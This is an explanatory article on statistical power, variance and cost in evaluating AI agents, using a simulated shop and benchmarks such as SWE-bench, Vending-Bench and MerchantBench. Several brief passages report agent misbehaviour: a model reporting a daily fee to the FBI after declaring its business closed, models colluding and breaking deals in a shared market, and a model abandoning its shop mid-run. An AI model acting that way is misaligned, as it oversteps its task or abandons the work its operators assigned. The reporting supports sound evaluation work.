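# Statistical power and cost when evaluating AI agents on slow, rare or noisy outcomes

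## What it takes to tell two agents apart

Evaluating an AI agent means giving it a task and measuring how well it does. An agent is an AI model and the software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running programs, sending messages or placing orders. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) likewise defines an agent as a model paired with a "scaffold". A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from start to finish (researchers also call it an "episode" or "trajectory"). The outcome is the final result an evaluator uses to judge the run, such as a profit, a solved problem or a correct forecast. Latency is the time between an agent's action and when its outcome is known. It is about a second for an arithmetic problem and a year for a forecast about next year's inflation.

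Two runs of the same agent on the same task rarely end the same way. The model picks its words partly at random, and a simulated environment may also draw its customers, prices or breakdowns at random. A seed is the number that fixes these draws, and changing it can change the outcome even when the agent stays the same. An evaluator who wants to know which of two agents is better therefore has to separate a lasting difference from luck, usually through repetition. Repetition is easy with short questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example in which a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two models, and few developers would find that many questions a burden. Repetition is harder when each run is a year of trading, which yields only one profit figure.

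### A shop run for a year

Suppose an agent manages a simulated shop for one year and is scored on its final profit. The shop and its figures are invented, but developers do test agents on year-long business simulations. Agent A's true mean profit, the average over an endless series of runs, is $6,000, and agent B's is $5,000. The evaluator sees neither mean. Each agent's profits have a standard deviation of $2,000, which is the typical distance of a single run from the mean. If the profits follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of runs fall within $2,000 of the mean and about 95% within $4,000. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, here 4,000,000.

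One run of each agent is weak evidence of which is better, because B, the worse agent, earns more than A in 36% of such comparisons. Averaging several runs gives a steadier estimate. The average's standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value caused by sampling, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives $894 for five runs and $252 for 63. The difference between two agents' averages has a larger standard error than either average, because both vary by chance. It equals the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With five runs each, that is $1,265, and B still has the higher average about one time in five.

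Suppose A averages $6,400 over five runs and B averages $5,200 over another five, with a standard deviation of $2,000 for each agent, as expected. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of experiments. With many runs, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but with five runs per agent the multiplier rises to 2.31 because the evaluator must also estimate the standard deviation from those few runs. The interval for A's lead is therefore about −$1,700 to +$4,100. Because this range contains zero, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual test.

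Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It can give a false positive, which is a significant result when the agents do not differ, or it can miss a difference that exists. The evaluator sets the probability of a false positive in advance, usually at 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists, and the usual target is 80%. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) traces both numbers to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false positive as roughly four times as serious as a miss and offered that ratio as a default for behavioural research. Evaluators of AI agents can choose a different ratio.

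Random seeds alone can produce a false positive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports training a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and splitting the runs into two groups of five. A test comparing the groups gave a p-value of 0.0016, which means that a gap at least as large as the observed one should occur about once in 600 tries if no true difference exists. So small a value hints that the test's assumptions failed, in addition to any effect of luck. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) warns that a test's stated error rates become inaccurate when its assumptions don't hold.

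### How many runs a given gap needs

Planning turns this reasoning round. With n runs per agent, the standard error of the gap is the standard deviation times √(2/n). To count as significant, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap itself varies from one experiment to the next, and it clears that line in 80% of experiments only if the true gap lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true gap must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives the planning formula for two independent groups:

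**runs per agent = 15.7 × variance / difference²**

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An evaluator who wants 90% power replaces 15.7 with 21. Bjarnason and his co-authors derive the formula for AI agents, and *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives the same one for clinical trials. The formula assumes that runs are independent and that the two groups have equal numbers of runs and equal variances.

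For the shop, detecting a true gap of $1,000, a fifth of profit, takes 15.7 × 4,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 62.8, or 63 runs per agent. For two agents, that is 126 simulated years of trading.

Halving the difference between two agents quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning, applies the formula to a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 3 points takes 44. A gain of 2 points, the size of many published gains, takes about 99.

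The formula assumes the standard deviation is known. When the evaluator has to estimate it from a few runs, the exact calculation, which uses the noncentral t distribution, gives a larger number of required runs. Naqvi and colleagues recommend the exact calculation when each group has fewer than about 30 observations. For the shop, the formula and the exact calculation compare as follows.

| True gap in mean profit | Runs per agent, planning formula | Runs per agent, exact t-test | Power with five runs per agent |
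|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 4 | 6 | 79% |
| $2,000 | 16 | 17 | 29% |
| $1,000 | 63 | 64 | 11% |
| $500 | 252 | 253 | 6% |

The correction adds only one run to a design with 63, but it matters when there are only five. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power. With five runs per agent, it is about $3,540 by the simple formula and about $4,050 by the exact one. Five runs per agent can therefore reliably detect only gaps of about two standard deviations or more, which is larger than most improvements a developer would be glad to have.

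The same correction appears in research on agents. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study of models that revise the software around them, needs 12 independent lineages of revisions to detect a 10-point gain by the normal approximation and 14 by the exact method. Bjarnason and colleagues, who had agents repair software, use the approximation throughout. Each of their runs covers all 500 tasks, which averages out much of the luck, and the standard deviation of scores between runs is 0.7 to 1.8 points. For a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they call for 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. For some large gains, their table lists a single run per agent. A single run can be enough only if the evaluator already knows the standard deviation from elsewhere, since it can't be estimated from one run.

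The difference is the easier of the two inputs to get wrong. It should be the smallest gap that would change a decision, and Hickey and colleagues point out that this is a question for people who know the subject, not for the statistician. An evaluator who hopes for a $1,000 lead and plans the test around it has about a 40% chance of detecting a true lead of $600.

### Successes and failures

Many outcomes are either yes or no. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the variance of a single run is p × (1 − p), which is largest when p = 0.5. The number of runs needed per agent becomes 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the two agents' success rates.

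The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has an exercise called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. One model succeeded twice as often as the other, but ten attempts each are too few to rank them reliably.

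Fisher's exact test suits counts this small. Given nine successes in twenty attempts, it calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3, in either direction, would be if the two models were equally good. The result is p = 0.37. The model with 6 successes in 10 would have needed 9 for the difference from the other's 3 to be significant. On its own, 6 of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and 3 of 10 with one from 7% to 65%.

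If the true rates were 60% and 30%, ten attempts per model would detect the difference only about one time in eight. The formula gives 40 attempts per model, and a correction that brings it closer to the exact test raises this to nearly 50. AISI reports the counts without a significance test and does not rank the two models on them. Some of its findings don't depend on comparing models. For example, Mythos Preview also completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before, and a single success would have been enough to show that it can be done.

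Very small samples can make statistical significance impossible. With three attempts per agent, p = 0.10 even if one agent succeeds every time and the other never does. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through experiments from psychology, dropped a test that rested on four trials because no result could reach p < 0.05. In the same benchmark, a normal approximation for comparing two proportions had produced p-values that were typically 2.4 times too small, which is a reason to use an exact test.

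### Slow, rare and noisy outcomes

Three different properties make an outcome hard to use, and they enter the calculation in different places.

A noisy outcome varies a lot between runs of the same agent, relative to the differences that matter. This raises the variance in the numerator, so more runs are needed. If the shop's standard deviation were $4,000 instead of $2,000, detecting a $1,000 gap would take 252 runs per agent.

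An outcome is rare when it occurs in a small fraction of runs, such as a serious failure once in a thousand. The variance p × (1 − p) is then small, but so is the difference between the agents, and the formula divides by the square of that difference. Telling success rates of 60% and 30% apart takes about 40 runs per agent. Telling failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 apart, also a factor of two, takes about 47,000 runs per agent. For rates near zero, the normal approximation also needs replacing.

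Latency does not appear in the formula, but a slow outcome uses up more of the evaluator's time budget. If the shop were real and each run took a year, 63 runs per agent would require 126 shops for one year or two shops for 63 years. Running copies in parallel can shorten the wait to a single latency but no further, and every revision of the agent restarts the wait.

These properties often occur together. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), AI agents forecast real events, so each forecast can be scored only after the event, and the gaps between good forecasters are tiny. The paper simulates gaps of 0.003 to 0.008 between an agent and the market's consensus forecast. Detecting them takes between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions, and a ranking this fine would take several years by the paper's estimate. The gap between an agent and random guessing is about 0.14, which fifty rounds are easily enough to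 detect.

Clinical researchers have long needed larger samples than they can afford. Hickey and colleagues suggest first calculating the power of the sample they can afford. If that is too low, the options include choosing an outcome that registers more events, pooling with other centres, and reducing variability.

### When a test finds no difference

A finding of "no significant difference" depends on the experiment as well as the agents. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists three possible explanations for such a finding: there is no effect, there is a real effect that the study lacked the power to detect, or the data are too ambiguous to tell. For two different agents, the first explanation is the least likely. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* argues that some true effect nearly always exists and that the open questions are its direction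 and size.

In the shop example, a non-significant result from five runs per agent is only weak evidence that the agents are level. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 50% chance to the agents being level and a 50% chance to A leading by $1,000. With five runs each, the test is non-significant 95% of the time if they are level and 89% of the time if A leads, so a non-significant result should raise the probability that they are level from 50% to about 52%. With 64 runs each, a non-significant result would raise it to about 83%.

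Low power also inflates the gaps that reach significance. With five runs per agent and the usual scatter, an observed gap must exceed about $2,900 to be significant. If the true lead is $1,000, a significant result will typically show a lead about three times that size or more. Naqvi and colleagues describe the same exaggeration in underpowered research on teaching.

An evaluator who wants to claim that two agents are equally good needs a different procedure. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests, among other methods. In an equivalence test, the evaluator sets a margin in advance that is too small to matter, and declares the agents equivalent only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. This takes at least as many runs as finding a difference. If the two shopkeepers truly earn the same, the evaluator needs 69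 runs per agent to show with 80% power that their earnings are within $1,000 of each other, and about 275 to show that they are within $500. With five runs each, even identical averages would be consistent with a true gap of up to about $2,350.

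## Where the noise comes from and what counts as an independent sample

The planning formula takes a single variance, which is simple in the shop example because every run uses the same task. Most evaluations average over many tasks, and their scores vary both because tasks differ in difficulty and because an agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time.

### Tasks and runs

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent k times on each of m tasks and averages all the results. The between-task variance measures how widely the agent's true success rates on the individual tasks spread. The within-task variance measures how much repeated runs of a single task differ, averaged over the tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, combine the two:

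**variance of the average score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / k) / m**

A fixed number of runs usually gives a more precise estimate when spread over more tasks, because adding tasks reduces both between-task and within-task noise, while repeating the same tasks reduces only within-task noise.

To estimate how good an agent is on the benchmark's own tasks, an evaluator can treat their difficulty as fixed and count only the within-task variation. Estimating how good it is on tasks of that kind also requires counting the between-task variation, because a different selection of tasks could have given a different score. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) favours this broader question and treats a benchmark as a draw from an unseen "question universe". Designers seldom draw tasks at random from a defined population, though, so even a standard error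 that includes between-task variation is probably too small.

If an agent succeeds in 60% of runs on 100 tasks, the total variance of its yes-or-no outcomes is p × (1 − p) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of that, 0.144 could come from differences between tasks and 0.096 from differences between runs of the same task.

| Runs per task | Standard error, these 100 tasks | Standard error, tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
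| 1 | 3.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 1.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 1.0 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 3.8 points |

Going from 10 to 100 runs per task costs 9,000 more runs and tells the evaluator almost nothing new about tasks of this kind.

### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the within-task part using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported faults in open-source software. The agent changes the code, and automated tests check the repair. They tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its next token (a word fragment). Each of the twelve configurations made ten passes, or "sweeps", through all 500 tasks, for an unusually large total of 60,000 runs.

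The best and worst sweeps of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, averaged 31.4% with the simpler scaffold, and its sweeps ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who compared two single sweeps could therefore mistake a three-point difference for an improvement when nothing had changed. The variation is easier to see on individual tasks. With the other scaffold, the same model solved 34.4% of tasks in an average sweep, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

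The spread between sweeps also shows how much of the variance is within tasks. For that second configuration, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, or half of the total. Averaging ten sweeps then gives a standard error of about 0.5 points for these 500 tasks and about 1.6 points when generalizing to similar tasks.

At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, so in principle every sweep should be identical, but the standard deviation between sweeps was still 1.0 to 1.8 points. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how a server groups its requests, and a tiny error can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The standard deviation was not lower at temperature 0 than at the recommended setting in any of the six comparisons. The largest rise, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, is within what chance could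 produce with ten sweeps each, so the data don't establish that temperature 0 increases the noise. Temperature 0 can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview's score with the simpler scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Runs of the same task diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median first difference came at token 5 with the recommended temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model wrote the same 93 tokens about a fault in the web framework Django. One run then looked for a particular class in a single file, while the other searched the whole directory. The first put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program, and the second fixed the fault. A small difference can therefore decide an outcome, but we can't infer from this example how often that happens, and many runs that diverge within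 a few tokens still end the same way.

The table of required runs uses the standard deviation between sweeps of the same 500 tasks, so its figure of nine sweeps per agent for a 2-point gain applies only to those tasks. The table's one-sweep and two-sweep entries also require an outside estimate of the noise. For example, it lists two sweeps per agent for a 5-point gain and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the evaluator estimates the variance from those sweeps alone, the gap between agents must exceed 4.30 standard errors instead of 1.96 to be significant, and the power is about 45%. A third sweep per agent raises the power to about 86%.

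### What a repeated run is worth

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same task. It equals 1 if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others, and 0 if it has the same chance on every task. Putting it into the variance formula gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be as precise as the data at hand. For n runs in groups of k:

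**effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)**

Mustahsan and colleagues ran models 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning, web search and other tools. On the 26 hardest, GPT-5 with search answered 44.2% correctly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.629. For estimating accuracy on questions of this kind, its 1,664 runs are equivalent to 41 independent ones. A million runs on the same questions would add nothing to that, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of questions divided by the correlation. The standard error is about 7.8 points for questions of this kind and 0.7 points for these 26 alone. The paper also gives the simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n), which treats every run as independent. Here it gives 1.2 points, which is too small for the first purpose and too large for the second.

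They also recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation rises too. That rule is too strict, because the correlation depends on the tasks as well as on the agent's consistency. Suppose an agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, and its successor passes each task 90% of the time. The successor is better, with accuracy up from 50% to 90%, but the correlation falls from 1 to 0.

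Using only a few runs per task also overstates the correlation. For GPT-4o on the same 26 questions, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. This happens because the estimate of between-task variance comes from the spread of the task averages, which still contain a good deal of run-to-run noise when there are few runs.

The same arithmetic applies whenever records come in related groups. Anthropic gives the example of several reading questions about one passage, and reports that standard errors that account for such grouping can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it. In those cases the variance is more than nine times as large, so the effective sample size is less than a ninth of the number of records.

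### Ten agents, fifty days, one market

Independent samples are harder to get in live markets. Suppose ten agents trade in the same market for 50 days and the evaluator records each agent's daily return, giving 500 records. If two agents' returns on the same day have a correlation of 0.8, because both mostly rise and fall with the market, each day's returns form a group of ten and the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 61. With a thousand agents over the same 50 days, it would still be below 63.

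Even 61 is generous, because it is correct only if the days are independent. Returns may carry over from one day to the next, and all 50 days may belong to a single rising market. To learn how the agents would do in another period, the evaluator has to treat the whole history as one group, and has only one such group. A correlation of just 0.05 between any two records from the same period would reduce the 500 records to an effective sample of 19. The evaluator can't check that correlation either, because estimating how much periods differ takes at least two periods. A single sweep of a benchmark has the same problem, but running another sweep takes hours rather than the months needed for another market history.

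Comparing agents with each other cancels out market movements that affect them equally (a later section covers such paired comparisons), but not those that affect them unequally. Suppose one agent keeps all its money in shares and another keeps half, and shares rise by 10%. The first leads by 5 percentage points without having picked better shares, and it would trail if the market fell. A steady lead over fifty days can therefore be due entirely to the market having risen in that period. The evaluator can repeat the test in other periods or limit the claim to this one, but testing more agents over the same period won't help.

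### The software around the model

The software around the model, called a harness, controls what text the model sees, which tools it has and when it retries. The effect of changing the harness can be much larger than the run-to-run noise. In the data from Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one harness and 34.9% with the other, while the standard deviation across sweeps was at most 1.5 percentage points for either configuration.

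An agent includes its harness, the software around the model, so these are two different agents and the gap between them is not luck. The harness becomes a source of error when someone uses the scores to rank models, because the ranking is based only on the harnesses the evaluator tried, usually just one.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. Changing the harness produced an average variance of 18.48 squared points, 7.8 times the 2.37 produced by changing the model. In six of nine comparisons, two models swapped rank when the harness changed.

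The design favours a high ratio because it compares models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, but harnesses that range from a bare loop to one with self-checks and rollback. The paper doesn't claim that the ratio is universal. The measured variance between models may also be mostly noise. If the within-task variance resembled that in the larger study, chance alone would produce a variance of roughly 2 to 4 squared points between equally good models. So the harness effect is probably real, but the ratio is unreliable, and chance could account for many of the reversals.

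### A year of business in one number

Scores averaged over 500 tasks are close to normally distributed. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this and found no significant departure from normality in eleven of their twelve configurations. The score from a simulated year of business isn't averaged over separate tasks, so one early mistake can ruin it.

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had each model run a simulated vending machine five times, each time starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean net worth, $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476. It increased its net worth in three runs, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in four but had a mean of only $907. A single run raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's mean to $572. Its other four runs failed within days without a sale, so they can't have ended above $500, and the fifth must have ended at around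 $900.

Most of this spread came from the agents, not the simulated customers. Typically, a model assumed a delivery had arrived on the morning of its expected date, failed to restock the machine, and then turned to something unrelated. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

Collapses like these make the usual confidence interval unreliable. Suppose a shopkeeper has a 20% chance of ending each run with nothing, and otherwise earns $10,000 on average with a standard deviation of $1,000. The true mean is $8,000 and the overall standard deviation is about $4,100, nearly all of it due to the collapses. About a third of five-run evaluations will contain no collapse. Their 95% intervals will typically run from about $8,800 to $11,200, which excludes the true mean. Across all five-run evaluations, a nominal 95% interval would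 exclude the true mean about 30% of the time.

Newer simulations use stronger models but no more runs. According to Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, Vending-Bench 2 covers a full year, adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries, and averages the final balance over five runs per model. Its maker, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. In a version with three models running competing machines on one street, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That score depends on the rivals' prices, so it isn't comparable with a score from a solo run. The shared market is again a problem, because the three balances from each run aren't independent of one another.

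*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) ran 18 models for five simulated years each. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, multiplying its starting capital by about 14. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs, and two of GPT-5.5's runs ended as early as day 17. Deterministic rules govern what customers buy and what suppliers accept, so nearly all the variation between runs must come from the models.

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures on spread in *MerchantBench*, a simulated online shop with randomly arriving orders. They tested eight models in two harnesses, the minimal ReAct and the fuller Hermes, running each combination three times for one simulated year, for 48 runs in total. They report the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for three configurations. The intervals below follow from those figures, with a multiplier of 4.30 because each configuration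 has only three runs.

| Model and harness | Mean final net assets (yuan) | Coefficient of variation | 95% interval from three runs (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 55.1% | −22,000 to 141,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 3.3% | 37,500 to 44,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 10.0% | 26,700 to 44,400 |

Qwen3.7-Max ranks first, but three runs are too few to show that it is better than the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes, which averaged 52,930 yuan. Confirming a gap that small would take about 200 runs of each, even if GPT-5.6 Sol were as steady as Claude Opus 4.8. The differences in steadiness are also uncertain. If all 16 configurations were equally steady and their results normally distributed, the highest and lowest estimates from three runs each would still be as far apart as 55.1% and 3.3% about one time in six.

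Larger differences remain clear despite the noise. Three human participants without experience in online retail averaged 217,610 yuan, far above the models' scores even allowing for any plausible error in them. The models' average net assets were 53% higher with Hermes than with ReAct, and seven of the eight models did better with Hermes. The logs help explain the poor runs. In one, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods.

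Three runs per model is common. *YC-Bench*, in which agents manage a simulated startup for a year, uses three seeds for each of the 12 models it tests.

### Whether longer tasks are noisier

Results like these suggest that long tasks are inherently noisier than short ones. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) predicted this in *Beyond pass@1* and tested it with 396 tasks, ten models and 23,392 runs. They expected the "variance amplification factor", which is the variance of success on long tasks divided by the variance on short ones, to be far above 1 for every model.

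The argument starts from a simple model in which each step fails independently with the same probability, and one failure ruins the run. At a failure rate of 1% per step, an agent completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task 50% of the time and a 300-step task 5% of the time. If p is the success rate, the variance p × (1 − p) is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.05 for these tasks. It rises until the success rate drops to 50%, then falls, because an agent that nearly always fails is predictable. So even this model doesn't imply that longer tasks always have higher variance, and the paper acknowledges the eventual decline.

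They expect real errors to be positively correlated, since a confused agent tends to stay confused, and argue that this makes the variance rise further and faster. Correlation can't do this directly for a yes-or-no outcome, because the variance depends only on the success rate. At a given failure rate per step, positive correlation raises the success rate by concentrating the failures in fewer runs. A success rate that falls faster than the independent model predicts would suggest that steps become more error-prone in longer tasks. They cite two models whose success rates fell faster. But by their rule of thumb, which treats a long task as four short ones, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than independence predicts.

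The measured factors were between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four strongest models and between 0.26 and 1.26 for the other six. Success rates alone nearly reproduce these factors, as the last column shows. Khanal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a high factor is a sign of capability, and they advise choosing models that combine it with high success on long tasks.

| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Reported factor | Ratio of p × (1 − p) |
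|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The other four models fit about as well. A high factor mostly means a model almost never fails short tasks and sometimes fails long ones. A model that succeeded 99% of the time on both would have a factor of 1 and be the better choice. The factor compares variance across tasks, so it can't show whether repeated runs of one long task vary more than repeated runs of a short one.

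Unlike success, profit has no ceiling and adds up over time. If the shop's daily profits were independent, doubling the run to two years would double the $1,000 gap between the agents but multiply the standard deviation by only √2, to about $2,830. The evaluator would need 32 runs per agent instead of 63, and about the same number of simulated years in total. If the effect of luck in the first weeks lasted the whole run, as it does when an agent gives up on its shop, the standard deviation would double along with the gap, and the evaluator would still need 63 runs per agent, each twice as long.

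## What a sample costs and how to spend a fixed budget

Runs require money, calendar time and human labour. Adding money is the easiest way to improve precision because it buys more runs, but it can't make a year-long run finish sooner.

### Money per run

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) quotes costs for three leading models as of June 2026 from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard run by the maker of the OpenHands coding agent. One pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715, $760 or $935, depending on the model, which is under $2 per task. Bjarnason and colleagues call for nine passes per agent to detect a 2-point gain, which at those prices would cost $13,000 to $17,000 for two agents. The 36 passes per agent for a 1-point gain would cost $51,000 to $67,000. A developer who retests after every change would pay this each time.

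Longer tasks cost more. Google's Android Bench 2.0 has 30 programming tasks that typically take experienced developers days or weeks, and each agent attempts every task five times. In the table for 11 November 2026 in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), the most expensive of 17 agents is Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its "max" setting. A full run cost $1,575 on average, or about $52 per task, and took 70.7 hours. If a full run means one pass through the tasks, as the label suggests, five passes cost about $7,900. The agent's pass rate across all five passes was 40%, with an interval from 24% to 56%.

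Evaluating the same model can cost very different amounts. An earlier table in Android Developers' *Android Bench 2.0* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $215 per full run, with a pass rate of 32.7%. In the November table, at the "max" setting, it cost $1,150 per run and passed 37.3%. The intervals for the two pass rates, 19% to 47% and 22% to 52%, overlap almost completely, so the evaluator paid five times as much per run for a gain that may be due to chance.

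Capping what an agent may spend makes runs cheaper but can change the result. AISI reported in March 2026 that modest limits on computation understate what models can do on cyber tasks, and it has since tested larger budgets in other fields. A capped evaluation therefore measures what the agent can do within the cap. Low cost can also result from failure. Android Developers warn that an agent that fails early on many tasks will look cheaper and faster than one that keeps working, and advise comparing costs only between agents with similar success.

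Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000.

### Calendar time

Running attempts in parallel can make an estimate more precise, but it doesn't shorten a single run. Each step of a run depends on the steps before it, so an evaluator can't split the steps among machines and run them at the same time. MLE-bench, which has agents enter 75 past data-science competitions, allows 24 hours per attempt on one graphics processor. Covering all the competitions takes 75 days with one processor and one day with 75. With 750 processors it still takes one day, but the evaluator gets ten results per competition instead of one.

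The 70.7 hours for Android Bench are likewise a total over 30 tasks, an average of about 2.4 hours each. If the tasks ran in parallel, the evaluator would have to wait only for the slowest. Each task needs at least 16 processors and 72 gigabytes of memory, so starting all 150 runs at once would take 2,400 processors and nearly 11 terabytes of memory.

In a live market, where parallel runs all share one period, evidence about other periods takes more calendar time, whatever the budget.

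### Human labour

People build the tasks, check the grading and sometimes do the tasks themselves to show how long they take. For Android Bench, expert engineers reviewed every task and test suite in nine rounds and rewrote tests that rejected working code. Measuring human performance on RE-Bench's seven research-engineering tasks took 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours, or up to 568 hours of skilled work.

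AI models can do some of the grading, but grading can cost more than the attempt being graded. PaperBench grades agents' replications of 20 research papers on 8,316 criteria. According to Hugging Face, an agent's attempt at one paper cost about $400. Grading it cost $66 with a small model and would have cost about $830 with a stronger one.

The evaluator pays once to build a task, no matter how many agents attempt it, but pays for grading after every run. This difference determines how to divide a budget between new tasks and repeated runs of existing ones.

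### How many repeats per task

Suppose each task costs a fixed amount to build and each run costs a fixed amount to carry out and grade. With k runs on each of m tasks, the budget is m × (task cost + k × run cost). The variance of the average score, from the previous section, is (between-task variance + within-task variance / k) / m. Solving the budget for m and substituting gives:

**variance = (between-task variance + within-task variance / k) × (task cost + k × run cost) / budget**

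Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k. One is k × between-task variance × run cost, which grows with k, and the other is within-task variance × task cost / k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so:

**best k = √(task cost / run cost × within-task variance / between-task variance)**

Running each task more times is worthwhile when tasks are expensive to build or when runs of the same task vary a lot. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. The formula applies to claims about tasks of this kind in general. If a claim covers only the existing tasks, only repeats reduce the uncertainty.

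For example, in the published results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 15 of the 30 Android tasks at least once in five attempts and never passed the other 15. These counts imply a within-task variance of about 0.077 and a between-task variance of about 0.170. Android Developers don't publish what a task costs to build, but if it costs $5,000 and each run costs $52.50, the best number of runs per task, k, is √(95 × 0.45), or between 6 and 7. For the same budget, the benchmark's five runs per task would give a standard error only 0.2% larger than the best k would.

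In that calculation, the whole cost of the tasks falls on one agent. One pass by all 17 agents in the table costs $5,856, or about $195 per task. If the other agents vary in the same way, the best k falls to about 3, because each repeat now requires 17 runs while the task still costs $5,000.

Now suppose a program generates the tasks, as a business simulator can generate new towns and customers. A new task costs $5 to check and a run costs $50. With the same variances, the formula gives 0.2 runs per task, which in practice means one. A budget of $10,000 then covers about 182 tasks, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. With five runs per task, the same budget would cover only 39 tasks, and the standard error would be 6.9 points.

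The Android tasks also show that more runs per task can add little precision. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, one run per task would give a 95% interval of about ±18 points, five runs give ±15, and unlimited runs would still give ±15 after rounding. Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit for 16 models on 99 programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five, and unlimited attempts would have narrowed the median model's interval by at most 14%. The models gave single answers rather than doing long agent runs, and they ran at a low temperature, which reduces the variation between attempts.

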